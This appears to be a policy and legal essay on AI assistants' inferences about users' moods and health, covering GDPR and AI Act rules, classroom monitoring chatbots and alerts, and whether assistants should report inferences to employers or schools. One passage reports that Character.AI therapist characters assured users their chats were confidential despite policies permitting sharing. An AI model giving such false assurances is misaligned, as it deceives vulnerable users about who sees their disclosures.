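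The controller must collect data for specified purposes and may not reuse them for incompatible ones. This rule, called purpose limitation, partly addresses how data are used, which Nissenbaum came to think her own theory left out. In the *Meta* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union stated that the controller bears the burden of proving that it collected data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and that it must tell people those purposes when it collects data from them. An employer that introduced the assistant to answer questions about leave could not quietly start using those questions as evidence of mood.

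The employer also needs a legal ground for each purpose. The judges in *Meta* read the "necessary for a contract" ground narrowly, requiring the processing to be objectively indispensable to the service rather than merely useful. An assistant can explain the sick-leave rules without estimating how anyone feels, so the employer has to rely on consent or its legitimate interests. An employee can seldom consent freely to a request from the firm that pays her, and the employer has to weigh its legitimate interests against hers.

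Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta* summarises a ruling that required a limit on how long a company may process personal data for targeted advertising. If courts extend this limit to AI assistants' memory of users, the effect could be considerable, since models infer far more from a long history than from one question.

The right of access would let the employee discover the ticket. In *YS* the judges accepted a full and intelligible summary of the data, but under the GDPR they have since required a faithful reproduction. She could also ask which outside recipients had received the data. In *Pankki S* (2023), the judges held that a company's own employees are not recipients when they act on its instructions, so she could learn more easily that the inference went to an insurer than that it went to her manager. This part of the GDPR treats both the manager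 and the occupational health nurse as the employer, whereas contextual integrity treats them as different recipients with different duties.

The right to correction is weaker still. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that an exam candidate cannot use it to correct wrong answers, but might use it if someone had mixed up the scripts. By the same logic, the employee could correct a ticket that drew on a colleague's conversation. She would find it harder to show that "possible depression" is inaccurate, because it states only a possibility, but she could ask the employer to add her own statement to the record. The judges also remarked that a candidate has a legitimate interest in objecting to the examiner's comments going to third parties without his permission, which may be the more useful part of the ruling.

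Regulators do enforce these general duties against chatbot makers. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes how Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American developer of the companion app Replika, five million euros in May 2025. The authority found that Luka had no proper legal basis for processing conversations and had not clearly told users what data it collected, why, and who received it. It did not have to decide whether the chatbot's conclusions about anyone were right to make these findings.

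### Data that reveal health or politics

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The categories include health, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Emotions are not among them, so a note that an employee was irritable on Tuesday is ordinary personal data. Article 9 does cover a note that she has depression, because it concerns her health.

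Most of what people tell an assistant is not sensitive on its face, so whether Article 9 of the GDPR protects it depends largely on whether the article covers facts that somebody could deduce. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it does in *OT* (2022), a case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A declaration could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could work out the declarant's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such data amounted to processing special category data.

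The judges' reasoning bears directly on depression because they declined to distinguish data "revealing" political opinions from data "concerning" health. Article 9 uses both words, and "concerning" might seem to require a closer link. The judges rejected this reading partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data refers to information that reveals a person's health status.

The *Meta* case went further. Facebook's owner had been collecting data about users' visits to other websites and linking the data to their accounts. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 9 applies if the data allow someone to reveal sensitive information, whether or not the information is correct or the company was looking for it. Article 9 would therefore cover all of an employer's depression flags, even if the assistant was only guessing and most of the flags were wrong.

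The judges also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Transcripts of an HR assistant fit that description well, because one employee will ask about chemotherapy appointments and another about leave for a union march.

Taken to its limit, this broad reading makes nearly all data sensitive. Wachter writes that "everything is potentially sensitive data", and offers this as a reason to give up the categories and regulate how companies use data. Even under the broad reading, an employer could still answer questions about sick leave, because one of the exceptions covers duties under employment law. That exception does not obviously cover a guess about who is depressed. The broad reading may therefore work tolerably well in practice, because the exceptions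 would permit most of the uses that should be allowed, but a company would have little certainty in advance about whether a particular use is legal.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers doubted that such systems work and thought employees and students would find it hard to refuse them.

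It is unclear whether the ban covers typed words. The prohibition does not mention biometric data, which come from a person's body or physical behaviour, such as the face, voice or gait. But elsewhere the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. In *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the European Commission uses that definition to interpret the ban. On its reading, the ban covers a system that infers emotion from the rhythm of someone's keystrokes but not one that infers it from what they write.

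Article 5 could reasonably be read to cover text. Lawmakers had a defined term available and did not use it there, and their worries about unreliability and unequal power apply just as much to text. However, the recital that explains the ban mentions biometric data, and a ban that covered text might also catch any office chatbot able to notice that a user was frustrated. The Commission's example, software that assesses the tone of an article, is very different from a private conversation about sick leave, but its list of exclusions covers all inference from non-biometric data. The German regulator's guide, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, adopts the same limit and notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice has the final say. Until that court rules, an employer can probably safely assume that Article 5 does not cover text. Its contract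 with the provider may be stricter, since OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* restates the ban without the biometric limit.

A small change in the product can bring it within the ban. If the employee speaks to the assistant and the system judges her mood from her tone of voice, the employer is infringing Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, finds it unclear whether the ban applies to a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. Many general assistants with a voice mode could raise the same problem.

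The organisation also doubts that the ban covers intentions. The definition of emotion recognition includes them, but Article 5 mentions only emotions, so a system that analysed video calls for signs that someone planned to resign might not be banned. The Commission's view is that the ban covers both emotions and intentions.

The exceptions are narrow. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices, excludes general monitoring of wellbeing, and says a system to detect burnout or depression at work would remain prohibited. "Safety" means protecting life and health, for example where stress or lost concentration would endanger someone operating dangerous machinery. The employer may not then use the data to judge the person's performance, and also has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

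The EU AI Act permits emotion recognition outside work and education but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. Deployers must also tell the people exposed to it. Both rules cover only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, so a company that infers feelings from typed messages does not have to notify its customers under this part of the Act, though it still must under the GDPR.

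The Act also treats workplace systems as high-risk, whether or not they use biometrics, if their purpose is to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or to inform decisions about promotion, dismissal or the allocation of tasks. Employers will have to tell workers before introducing such a system. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028.

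People who find work through apps, such as delivery riders, have much clearer protection than other workers. The EU's directive on platform work, which the Commission's guidelines describe as applying from December 2026, forbids platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban is not limited to biometric data, so a rider who types a message to a platform's assistant is better protected than an office worker who types the same message.

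### Inferences under American state law

The California Consumer Privacy Act expressly addresses the question on which *YS* and *Nowak* differed. It defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, attitudes or abilities. The Act applies to for-profit businesses that exceed certain revenue or data thresholds, and since January 2023 it has given employees the same rights as customers.

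In a formal opinion of March 2022, California Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded that people are entitled to see inferences that a business generated internally, whatever the source of the underlying information. This applies only if the business drew the inference from a kind of information listed in the California Consumer Privacy Act and used it to create a profile. A business need not reveal trade secrets, such as its algorithm, but it cannot withhold the inference merely by claiming that a trade secret is at stake. The opinion is persuasive authority and does not bind courts.

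California also gives people the right to correct inaccurate information and to restrict some uses of sensitive information, which includes health data. A business may generally use sensitive information until the person objects, if it has given notice and keeps to purposes that people would reasonably expect. The GDPR, by contrast, prohibits the use of sensitive data unless an exception applies.

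Several states have newer health data laws that explicitly cover inferences. Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. Colorado's privacy rules usually require consent for "sensitive data inferences", which include inferences about mental health. Neither state's protections apply to people acting in the course of their employment.

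Laws on neural data are less relevant to inferences from chats than they sound. In 2024, Colorado and California both extended their privacy laws to information from measurements of the nervous system, such as headset readings. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so its neural data provision covers an employer that uses brain signals to find out who is stressed but not one that infers it from a chat.

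The two systems give extra protection to different kinds of inference. The table covers inferences that an employer draws about an employee.

| Inference | Special category data under the GDPR | AI Act ban, from typed words | AI Act ban, from voice | Sensitive information in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritable today | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Depressed | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
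| Plans to resign | No | Probably not | Disputed | No |
| Favours a political party | Yes | No | Yes, under a separate ban | No |

The last row may surprise American readers. California's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs and union membership, but not political opinions.

### An assistant that tells managers who seems burnt out

Suppose an employer uses the system prompt to instruct its text assistant to send every manager a list each Friday of team members who seem burnt out, with a sentence of explanation. The employer wants managers to lighten those employees' workloads. One employee, who has asked about sick days and counselling, appears on the list.

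In the EU, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work probably does not stop the employer, because this assistant reads only text. The Commission's statement that burnout detection at work is prohibited concerns systems that use biometric data. The assistant may well count as high-risk under the Act because it monitors workers and influences how managers allocate tasks, but the resulting duties do not begin until December 2027.

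The GDPR is a much bigger obstacle. The entry on the list is the employee's personal data, and the employer is the controller. The employer might argue that Article 9, which restricts the use of health data, does not apply because the World Health Organization classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. That argument is unlikely to succeed after *OT*, in which the judges required only that a reader could deduce sensitive information from the data. An entry stating that someone is exhausted and asking about counselling allows a reader to deduce something about her mental health.

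The employer would therefore need an exception. Explicit consent is doubtful for the reason already given, and in any case each employee would have to give it before the assistant assessed her. The exception for employment law would require a law or collective agreement that authorised the processing, and a general duty to look after staff probably does not authorise lists of names. Another exception covers occupational medicine, but only if the person handling the data is under a duty of professional secrecy, so it could support a list sent to the occupational health nurse but not one sent to managers.

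Even if the entry fell outside Article 9, the employer would have to show that its interest in the list outweighed the employees' interests. The closest precedent is a Hungarian decision from 2022 against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in recorded telephone calls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian authority treated the results as ordinary rather than special category personal data, but still ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It held that the bank had to balance interests separately for employees because of their subordinate position. A regulator that took the same approach to text would probably ask why the employer could not survey its staff or offer counselling to everyone.

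The Friday list is therefore very likely unlawful in the EU, under the older and more general of the two laws. The employee might still find it difficult to act, and her manager has already read the list. She would have to suspect that it existed, ask for her data and complain to an authority that may take a year or more to decide.

In California the employer could probably go ahead if it prepared properly. Under the Attorney General's reading, the entry would count as personal information, since the assistant adds to a record of each person's psychological state. The employer would have to disclose the practice in its privacy notice and show that the use was proportionate and consistent with what employees reasonably expect. That last condition would be the hardest to meet, because few people who ask about sick days expect the assistant to report on them to their manager. A clear notice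 would change that expectation, though, and the law doesn't generally require consent. Because the manager works for the same business, the transfer isn't a sale that the employee could opt out of.

California regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require businesses to assess the risks before using automated processing to infer things like an employee's health or performance from systematic observation. It is debatable whether reading chat messages counts as systematic observation. From January 2027, further rules will require businesses to notify employees when technology replaces human judgement in significant decisions such as pay or dismissal, and in some cases to let them opt out. These rules probably would not apply to a list that only advises managers.

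The employee's best protection in California may come from outside privacy law. State discrimination law restricts employers' inquiries into whether an employee has a mental disability, and it protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to have one. If her manager passed her over for promotion because of the list, she could sue even if she had no mental disability. She would have to prove the connection, and she might get the evidence by using her right to see the inference. She would find it much harder to challenge a manager who merely began to treat her as fragile.

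## What operators receive about users today

SchoolAI, an American company, sells schools a chatbot for classwork. During lessons, its teacher dashboard shows a label beside each pupil's name, such as Curious, Passionate, Struggling, Discouraged or Frustrated. SchoolAI's *Your Guide to Mission Control* calls these labels "Headlines" and describes them as real-time sentiment labels generated by AI. Discouraged means that the pupil has lost motivation or thinks poorly of their own ability, and Frustrated means that their language shows irritation or anger.

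Each label is a report to the teacher. SchoolAI bases the labels only on what the pupil types and requires clear evidence before assigning one. That should prevent the wildest guesses, but a pupil who types "I'm hopeless at fractions" could be discouraged or could be hoping for an easier question. SchoolAI doesn't say in the guide how often the labels are right, or whether pupils can see their own. The teacher can at least go over and ask the pupil. But SchoolAI also promotes the dashboard to school leaders and coaches, who may never have met the pupil, as a way to follow pupils' thinking in every classroom.

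### Safety notifications from classroom chatbots

Classroom chatbots also notify staff when a conversation looks dangerous. SchoolAI emails the teacher who launched the session whenever its system detects a mention of self-harm, a mental health concern, a threat of violence or inappropriate content. SchoolAI explains in *Student Safety* that the system is deliberately cautious, so some flagged conversations turn out to be harmless. The company tells teachers that a notification is "not a verdict" and asks them to read the whole conversation before acting.

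This is sensible advice about a single notification, but district leaders can also break notifications down by pupil and open the conversations behind them, according to SchoolAI's *Understanding District-Wide Alert Reports*. A pupil who likes writing dark poetry could collect a dozen false flags in a year, which might look like a pattern to someone at the district office.

MagicSchool, another classroom AI product, looks for subtler signs of distress. Its *Student Moderations* lists hopelessness, persistent sadness and withdrawal among the triggers for an urgent notification. Any mention of past self-harm also triggers one, even when the pupil is describing recovery. The system takes into account the assignment and the earlier conversation, and is supposed to ignore exaggeration such as "this homework is killing me".

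MagicSchool also flags pupils who ask the AI to complete an assignment for them. It suggests that teachers review these less serious flags and, if needed, document them under the school's usual discipline process. The same monitoring can therefore lead to a visit from the counsellor or a disciplinary record. MagicSchool tells schools to ask their account team who can see the notifications, which doesn't help pupils or parents who want to know.

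Other classroom chatbots send their notifications to different people. These chatbots include Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the American non-profit Khan Academy, and two run by Australian state governments, NSWEduChat in New South Wales and EdChat in South Australia.

| Chatbot | What triggers a notification | Who receives it first | Who may receive it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SchoolAI | Self-harm, mental health concerns, threats, inappropriate content | The teacher who launched the session | Other teachers, administrators, any address the school adds |
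| MagicSchool | Self-harm, violence and distress, with lesser flags for misconduct | Recipients chosen by the district or school | Depends on the district's settings |
| Khanmigo, through a school district | A flagged chat | The teacher who set the work, or otherwise the pupil's main teachers | Designated administrators, if the flag is serious and the district has opted in |
| NSWEduChat | Disclosures related to self-harm | The school | The state's child protection department, in very rare cases |
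| EdChat | Content that the safety filter blocks | The principal | A colleague the principal chooses, such as a wellbeing leader |

The New South Wales Department of Education is fairly open with parents about its practice with NSWEduChat, a chatbot for pupils from year 5 upwards. In the *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice*, it tells them that teachers may be able to review conversations and will know which child wrote them. It treats the consent parents gave to online services at enrolment as covering the chatbot, though children may choose not to use it. The department doesn't explain in the notice what it tells the children.

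Notifying a school is of limited use if nobody is there to respond. South Australia's Department for Education says in *EdChat* that it does not monitor the chatbot in real time, so a school may not hear until the next school day about something a pupil typed at night. It also says that EdChat is not designed to support wellbeing. SchoolAI lets administrators limit one of its chat features to certain hours so that no notification arrives while staff are away.

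### Monitoring software and its false alarms

A school can find out what pupils tell a chatbot even if the chatbot notifies nobody. Gizmodo's *Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend, Police Say* describes a 13-year-old in Florida who allegedly asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. The alert came from Gaggle, a company that monitors school accounts and devices, not from OpenAI. In *How to Overcome AI Concerns and Unlock Its Power*, another vendor, Securly, advertises software that searches pupils' emails, web searches and conversations with AI chatbots for signs of distress.

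This kind of monitoring often continues after school. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell it. Twelve reported monitoring pupils around the clock, and ten used AI to flag activity. Only six reported that people reviewed the flags. Two offered crisis response by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion.

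Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* lists depression, suicidal thoughts, drug use, unhealthy relationships and credible threats of violence among the things the company looks for. Software flags an item, one human reviewer checks whether it is a false alarm, and a second judges how urgent it is. Gaggle then emails the school's chosen contacts or, in urgent cases, phones them. If it cannot reach them after three attempts and a child's life seems to be in imminent danger, it asks the police to check on the child.

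Gaggle stresses how rarely this happens. It classes about 0.0036% of items as incidents and contacts the police in about 0.41% of those. But it also says it analyses about 10 billion items a year. If all three figures describe the same year, they imply about 360,000 incidents and nearly 1,500 referrals to the police.

Gaggle tells pupils that it isn't trying to get them into trouble. In one answer it says it doesn't monitor web browsers, but in another it says it monitors activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome. It deletes harmless items after 30 days but may keep incidents until the pupil leaves the district.

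Vendors seldom publish their error rates, so the best evidence comes from a school district's records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of data from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle notified the district of more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

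If Gaggle followed its usual process, its reviewers had already checked these incidents, which suggests that human review let most of the false alarms through. The officials may have dismissed some real problems, and the figures don't include pupils in danger whom the software missed. School officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alarms.

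The people who receive a notification decide how to act on it, even if the vendor intended it as an early warning. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle notifications over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law on mental health evaluations. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her about her tan replied in a chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother says she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment".

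Even pupils who know about the monitoring may struggle to learn more. Students in Lawrence sued their district in August 2025, alleging unconstitutional searches. Student journalists had requested records about Gaggle and its replacement, ManagedMethods, and the district had tried to charge them almost $13,000. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026), a federal judge ruled that the district had not acted in good faith when it failed to answer in time. The main lawsuit was ongoing in late July 2026.

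### Logs and sentiment scores at work

Under OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), teachers who use ChatGPT for Teachers agree that their school may access, modify or delete their messages and the replies. A teacher can open an account alone and later have it moved into a workspace that the school manages. Administrators can then see content and activity for "legal, safety, or policy needs", and "policy needs" could cover a great deal. OpenAI warns teachers about this and tells them to use the account only for their work.

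The terms also prohibit using the model's output about a person to make important decisions about them, including employment decisions. A head teacher who pasted a colleague's chats into ChatGPT, asked whether she seemed burnt out and relied on the answer in deciding whether to renew her contract would break that rule. It is much less clear that the rule would apply if he read the chats himself and reached the same conclusion.

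Some institutions promise their users more privacy. Syracuse University tells users in *AI Data and Privacy* that conversations in general-purpose tools such as Claude Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot are "between you and the tool". It distinguishes these tools from Clementine, which hosts assistants built for particular purposes. The assurance may describe the university's policy rather than a technical limit, so anyone planning to discuss their health with a workplace assistant may want to ask whether an administrator could open the log.

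Employers can also buy software that scores the sentiment of messages between staff. A score attached to a name clearly reports something about that person. A team average reveals less, but it may still expose one person's mood if the team is small. Suppose a team of four usually averages 7 out of 10 and then falls to 5.5. A manager who knows that three of them are as cheerful as ever can work out that the fourth has dropped to about 1. This is harder in larger groups, so the minimum group size the employer sets for showing an average matters. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work probably does not cover such scores.

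### Frustration scores in customer service

Budapest Bank used software to analyze emotion in recorded customer calls and help decide which dissatisfied customers to call back first. The Hungarian data protection authority stopped the analysis in 2022 and found that the bank had not properly informed callers about it.

An assistant that handles typed messages can similarly transfer a customer to a person when a frustration score passes a threshold, and may attach a summary or priority tag. The customer notices the transfer but usually can't see the score. The agent who takes over can apologise, skip the standard questions and start solving the problem. If the company saves the score in the customer's record, other staff can use it long after the problem has been solved, and the customer has no obvious way to find out.

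### Wellbeing apps, companions and advertising

People who use wellbeing apps expect to talk about their feelings, so they are less surprised that the app infers their mental state than by who receives the inference. *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026) reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media and Stanford University's Brainstorm Lab rated two apps for schools, Sonar and Alongside, as minimal and low risk. On Sonar, pupils text with human coaches, while AI supplies context from earlier contact, suggests replies and flags concerns. Alongside's chatbot notifies counsellors and administrators when a pupil raises a high-risk topic.

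*Alongside Builds Mental Health App for Students, by Students*, a Government Technology article, reports that most conversations with the app trigger no notification, but staff can still see which kinds of problem come up most often. At one school, staff also learned through the app that a distraught pupil's older sibling had died by suicide, which a staff member said they should already have known. The school understandably wanted this information, which was a fact about the pupil's family rather than a guess about her mood.

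The assessment also found that Alongside struggled to detect signs of eating disorders, a problem the company says it has since addressed. The assessors rated the free version of Wysa, another app, an "unacceptable" risk, partly because teenagers could easily leave its suicide crisis pathway without any follow-up. Wysa objects that they tested a product for adults, not the one it sells to schools. Depending on what a school buys, the school version can notify the school when a pupil clicks through to call a crisis hotline. This click is better evidence than a mood score, but a pupil who expects the school to find out may decide not to call.

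Companion apps, which offer friendship or emotional support, can mislead users about confidentiality. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five popular "therapist" characters on Character.AI. All five claimed, when asked, that the conversation was confidential, and one promised that it "stays just between you and me". The company's policies broadly allow it to share user data with third parties, though this doesn't prove that anyone has received a particular user's conversations. The Congressional Research Service notes in *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) that much of what is known about how people interact with chatbots comes from short-term studies or from the companies.

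Much of the worry about general-purpose chatbots concerns advertising. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a study of privacy policies at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six used chats to train their models by default, though some let users opt out. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have many other products, also routinely combined chats with data such as searches and purchases.

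Jennifer King, who led the study, describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks a chatbot for low-sugar recipes, the company's system classifies that person as vulnerable on health grounds, and they start seeing advertisements for medicines. She worries that the information could eventually reach an insurer. The researchers found that the companies' policies left out essential information about their practices.

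A chatbot company can pass on an inference through advertising even if it never sells a list of names. Suppose a drug maker pays to show an advertisement only to people the chatbot company has classed as probably diabetic. The drug maker doesn't know who they are at first, but when one of them clicks on the advertisement and fills in a form with their name, it learns that this person was classed as probably diabetic. The user saw an ordinary advertisement and may not realize that responding to it revealed this.

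### Service use and surveillance use

Operators use these inferences in two broad ways. In service use, an inference improves the help the user gets in the same conversation, as when Sonar's software flags a worry and the coach replies with more care. In surveillance use, an inference informs a decision about the user outside that conversation, as when an employer consults a burnout score before offering a promotion.

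The same label can have both service and surveillance uses. If a teacher sees a pupil labelled Frustrated and comes over to explain the question, that is service use, even though the inference has left the chat. If the same teacher later cites the label in a report on the pupil's behaviour, that is surveillance use.

Some uses are hard to classify. SchoolAI promotes its data as a way to notice pupils who need more support before they need a formal referral. Extra support is a kind of help, but this counts as surveillance use because somebody decides on the support outside the conversation. Grading pupils on their chats with an AI, which EdSurge discusses in *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence*, is also surveillance use. Seeing how a pupil reasons may well lead to fairer marks than seeing only the answer, but pupils who know that the chat is graded may be slower to admit that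 they are lost.

Some surveillance use is easy to defend, even though the word "surveillance" sounds like a condemnation. When Alongside tells a counsellor that a pupil may be suicidal, it informs a decision outside the chat, and few people would want that information withheld. Surveillance use still needs its own justification, unlike service use, partly because users may be unable to correct mistakes. In service use, a user can often correct a mistake by saying "I'm not upset, I just want the form", but a user who doesn't know that somebody is consulting the inference elsewhere can't do that.

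Suppose a customer tells a retailer's assistant that her kettle has arrived broken for the second time. In what would be service use, the assistant scores her as highly frustrated and transfers her to an experienced agent, who sends a new one. A month later she asks for a refund on a toaster, and the refund team sees the old score in her record. The team might refuse because she looks like a difficult customer, or pay quickly to keep her quiet. Either would be surveillance use, because her mood during the kettle conversation would be affecting a decision about a toaster. Paying quickly is harmful too, since an equally deserving customer who stayed polite may get nothing.

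Suppose the assistant can offer refunds itself and offers larger ones to customers who seem frustrated. This counts as service use because it happens within one conversation and gives the customer more help. It is still a poor way to decide refunds. A customer's mood has nothing to do with whether the kettle works, an unreliable frustration score could change the amount from one run to the next, and customers would soon learn to sound angry. The distinction is useful for identifying inferences that affect decisions elsewhere, but a decision within the conversation can still be unfair.

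Routing can also affect refunds. If only senior agents can approve refunds and only frustrated customers reach senior agents, the frustration score influences who gets a refund without appearing in the refund team's records. The retailer could avoid this by giving every agent the same power to approve refunds. It could also delete the score when the conversation ends and keep a note that two kettles arrived broken, which is more useful to the next agent.

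## Whether an assistant owes users confidentiality towards the operator

A retailer that deletes its frustration scores does so by choice and could stop at any time. A duty of confidentiality would instead require an assistant not to tell the operator what it infers about users, even if the operator wants to know. A model probably can't owe anybody anything, so in practice the duty would fall on the provider that trains it and the operator that deploys it.

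1. Users talk to an assistant in order to get help.
2. They cannot see what it infers about them.
3. The operator often has power over them.
4. A report therefore turns their request for help against them.

### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that people mostly want help. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 96% of 300 American ChatGPT users said they used it to search for information and 52% to ask for advice. Almost half had discussed their health with it, and 27% had used it for mental health support.

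People also tend to tell an assistant only what it needs to know to help them. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Asked whether they had mentioned their disability, six first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One blind participant tells the assistant to leave out asterisks because of a screen reader. Another participant, looking for accessible outings, had mentioned using a wheelchair but never the condition behind it.

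Some users are exceptions because, unlike an employee who asks how many sick days she has left, they are talking to the operator through the assistant. Someone who complains to a shop's assistant wants the shop to hear about it, and a pupil who types "this is pointless" may be hoping that the teacher will notice.

There is fairly good evidence that users can't tell what a model could infer from their writing, but it concerns facts about people, not their moods. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short comments from which a model could infer one of eight attributes, such as the writer's age or occupation. Participants recognised the attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Occupation was the hardest to recognise. For example, a model could tell that the writer of "if anything folks respected me driving them around more" drove a taxi.

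The participants then tried to rewrite the comments to prevent the inference and succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. One participant changed the taxi driver's phrase to "when I gave them rides", which left the clue in place. The comments were synthetic and described other people, so participants may have cared less than they would about their own messages. But they knew there was something to find, unlike someone asking about a doctor's note.

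An operator could address this by showing users every inference. Taheri and colleagues recommend that an assistant do so when it infers a disability, and let the person confirm, correct or discard the inference. This would probably reduce the shock. When Monteiro and colleagues showed ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own histories, one woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." On average, participants rated their comfort at 1.74 out of 5 for inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, and at 3.17 for those they found intrusive but expected. But showing the employee the words "possible depression" would not stop her manager from reading them.

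Some operators have far more power over users than others. An employer can dismiss the user, a school can discipline her and an insurer can dispute her claim, while a shop can do little worse than refuse a refund. Taheri and colleagues interviewed a participant who had written details of a disability into an assistant's settings. The participant then applied for an internship at the company behind one of the assistants they used, and was quickly rejected. "I do wonder if they looked at my history", the participant said. Nothing suggests that the company did, but the applicant has no way to find out.

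Workers have similar worries about software that claims to detect emotions from voices, faces or text. They fear that it will watch and misunderstand them, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024). The same school's *Feeling unheard* describes a survey in which people of colour were generally more comfortable with such software than white people were, though not in some settings, such as job interviews.

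A report does not always turn the request against the user. If the occupational health nurse reads the ticket and offers the employee an appointment, the report may have helped the employee. But she could reasonably expect to decide for herself whether anyone at work learns about her state of mind, and any report takes that decision away from her. She also can't know who will read the ticket later, or for what purpose.

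She usually loses little if the assistant keeps quiet, because it can give her the help directly. It can tell her, without informing anybody else, that the health plan covers counselling and how to book it. The argument therefore supports a presumption against reporting, though danger to life may override it. The presumption is strong where the operator has real power over the user and the inference is sensitive, and weak where neither is true.

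### What users expect

In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 regular ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences and were more interested than upset, with average ratings of 4.33 and 1.67 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inaccurate inferences caused discomfort slightly more often than accurate ones (22 inferences versus 15).

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be if OpenAI used each inference to improve later conversations, if advertisers used it to target them, and if outside tools used it to act on their behalf.

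| Average comfort, out of 5 | The AI platform | Advertisers | Outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

The participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform but had made no such agreement with the others. They also objected to inferences that didn't account for why they had written something. One had brainstormed about acting for a course, and the software inferred that acting was a personal interest. Another, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember "any sort of emotional things".

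Tran and colleagues, by contrast, found that the recipient made no detectable difference to how people rated the sharing of their ChatGPT conversations. Each of the 300 participants rated 30 short scenarios, which varied the recipient, its location, the purpose, the kind of conversation, whether the user had consented or been informed, and whether anyone had anonymised the data or removed personal details. Ratings for a hospital, an insurer and a government agency were within about a point of one another on a 100-point scale. The purpose also made no detectable difference. Sharing conversations without informing the user lowered the rating by about four points, and leaving personal details in lowered it by about two.

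These effects are small compared with the general dislike of sharing. Even when a US hospital had asked for consent in advance and received anonymised conversations, the estimated appropriateness rating was only about 41, where 50 was neutral.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In every scenario that Tran and colleagues tested, the conversations went to someone else, and participants disliked all of the scenarios. Monteiro and colleagues found that comfort dropped sharply when the recipient was anyone other than the company people were already talking to. Both results fit the rule that what people tell an assistant should stay with the company they were talking to. But Monteiro and colleagues always paired each recipient with the same use, so their participants may have objected to the use, such as advertising, as much as to the recipient.

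It isn't obvious which side of that line an employer falls on. In interviews, Taheri and colleagues found that people had two different recipients in mind. Six of the 12 thought mainly of the assistant, which they saw as a helper that wouldn't judge them, and found it easier to confide in than a person. Three thought mainly of the company storing the data, and told the assistant less than they would tell somebody they trusted. With a workplace assistant, the organisation behind it may be the user's own employer. An employee who thinks mainly of the helper will be dismayed by a wellbeing ticket, while one who thinks mainly of the employer may have expected it and kept her questions vague.

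Interviews with 12 or 18 people can show that some people have a reaction and what reasons they give for it, but not how common it is. The participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were also unusually familiar with AI. A survey of 300 people gives more precise averages, but respondents risk nothing by rating an imaginary scenario and may behave differently in a real one. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that theirs would stay private, yet many discussed their health and finances anyway. None of the three studies examined how people would feel if an assistant at work or school reported its inferences about them to the employer or the school.

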